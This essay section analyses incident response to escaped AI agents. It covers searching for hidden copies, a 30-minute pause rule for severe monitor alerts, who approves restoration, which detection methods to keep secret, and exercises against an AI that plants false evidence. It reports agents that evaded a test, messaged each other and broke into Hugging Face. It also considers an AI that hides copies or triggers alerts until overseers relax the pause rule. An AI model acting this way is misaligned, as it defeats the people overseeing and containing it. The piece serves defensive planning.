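Gruetzemacher recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, mainly because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown that society can endure. The same investments would let officials keep the shutdown in place for longer and search more thoroughly. If containment cost only $500 million a week, for example, a third search would also be worthwhile.

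The 80% figure matters a great deal, and responders could measure it instead of guessing. Before the search, they could hide harmless test files on the network, then count how many the searchers find. The result would probably overstate how well they find real copies, because an escaped system might hide a copy better than a colleague hides a test file.

Responders also need to decide who will apply the standard. In July, agents began exchanging messages again a day after OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can approve restoration after an incident, but it has not said publicly what evidence that person would need. The decision should probably go to someone who isn't waiting to use the service again.

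### Speed, verification and secrecy

Responders can't always verify a warning before they have to act on it. Under OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The company is also building tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert. CISA is also pressing for speed, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

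The 30-minute rule makes sense because pausing a test does little harm and staff can easily reverse it. Applying the same rule to a region's electricity supply would be reckless. In general, responders can take low-harm, reversible steps on weak evidence and require proof only before taking drastic measures or declaring the incident over.

The rule might not have helped on June 27, though. The staff who answered that day's alert correctly worked out what the agents were doing but still advised that the run need not stop. The alert wasn't a false positive, so the outcome would have depended on whether anyone classed it as severe. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened, so this is weak evidence about how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar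 incident.

Frequent pauses would annoy the researchers whose work they interrupt. A system that could trigger alerts at will might keep triggering them until somebody relaxed the rule requiring a pause.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study. This would help defenders and let outsiders check OpenAI's account, but it would also show a future deceptive AI which traces exposed the agents. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are also public, so future AI models may well learn them in training.

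Some methods still work when the adversary knows about them. An escaped system gains little from knowing that a technician reads the electricity meter by hand, so responders can publish that method and invite criticism. They should keep other details private, such as which sites have extra sensors, when searches will happen and exactly what evidence would convince officials that the threat was gone. Secrecy can also shield bad ideas from criticism, as it did in James Angleton's CIA, so a few outsiders should review whatever responders keep private.

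### Has anyone rehearsed for an AI that plants evidence?

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues asked governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They wanted AI companies to establish escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also recommended that governments protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory incident reporting.

The US government's voluntary practices from October 2026 are its most detailed cybersecurity guidance on isolating AI models during tests, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include verifying containment before letting agents resume work.

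The guidance applies to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. Responders therefore need some idea of who or what caused an incident before they can tell whether it qualifies. Evidence that falsely pointed to a human hacker could lead them to use the wrong plan.

The guidance is also mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents. The opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Hugging Face was such a victim in July, when it had to fight off agents without knowing whose they were.

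*AI Incident Response*, NIST's slides from a May 2026 workshop, describes plans for two more sets of recommendations, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, listed "deceiver" among the roles that AI can play in an incident. In both of his examples, the AI deceives on a person's behalf, either by writing more convincing phishing messages for an attacker or by running a decoy for a defender.

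No published exercise appears to have included an AI system that plants false evidence for the people trying to contain it. RAND's players lacked information about the attacker but received no forged evidence. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation from a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes an exercise that comes closer. In it, a data scientist discovers bias in the deepfake detector that officials are using to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real. Players have to question a tool they rely on to expose deception, but no AI is trying to mislead them.

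AI companies also run private exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the political backlash after a catastrophe, and that this planning focuses on educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios but did not say which. Many people in the industry expect a major incident within six to twelve months.

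RAND could make a small change to its exercise to test whether players verify an attribution before acting on it. Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. In those runs, the facilitator could give some groups a wrong attribution, backed by forged records, and let every group request one independent check. RAND could then count how many groups asked for the check before choosing whom to confront.
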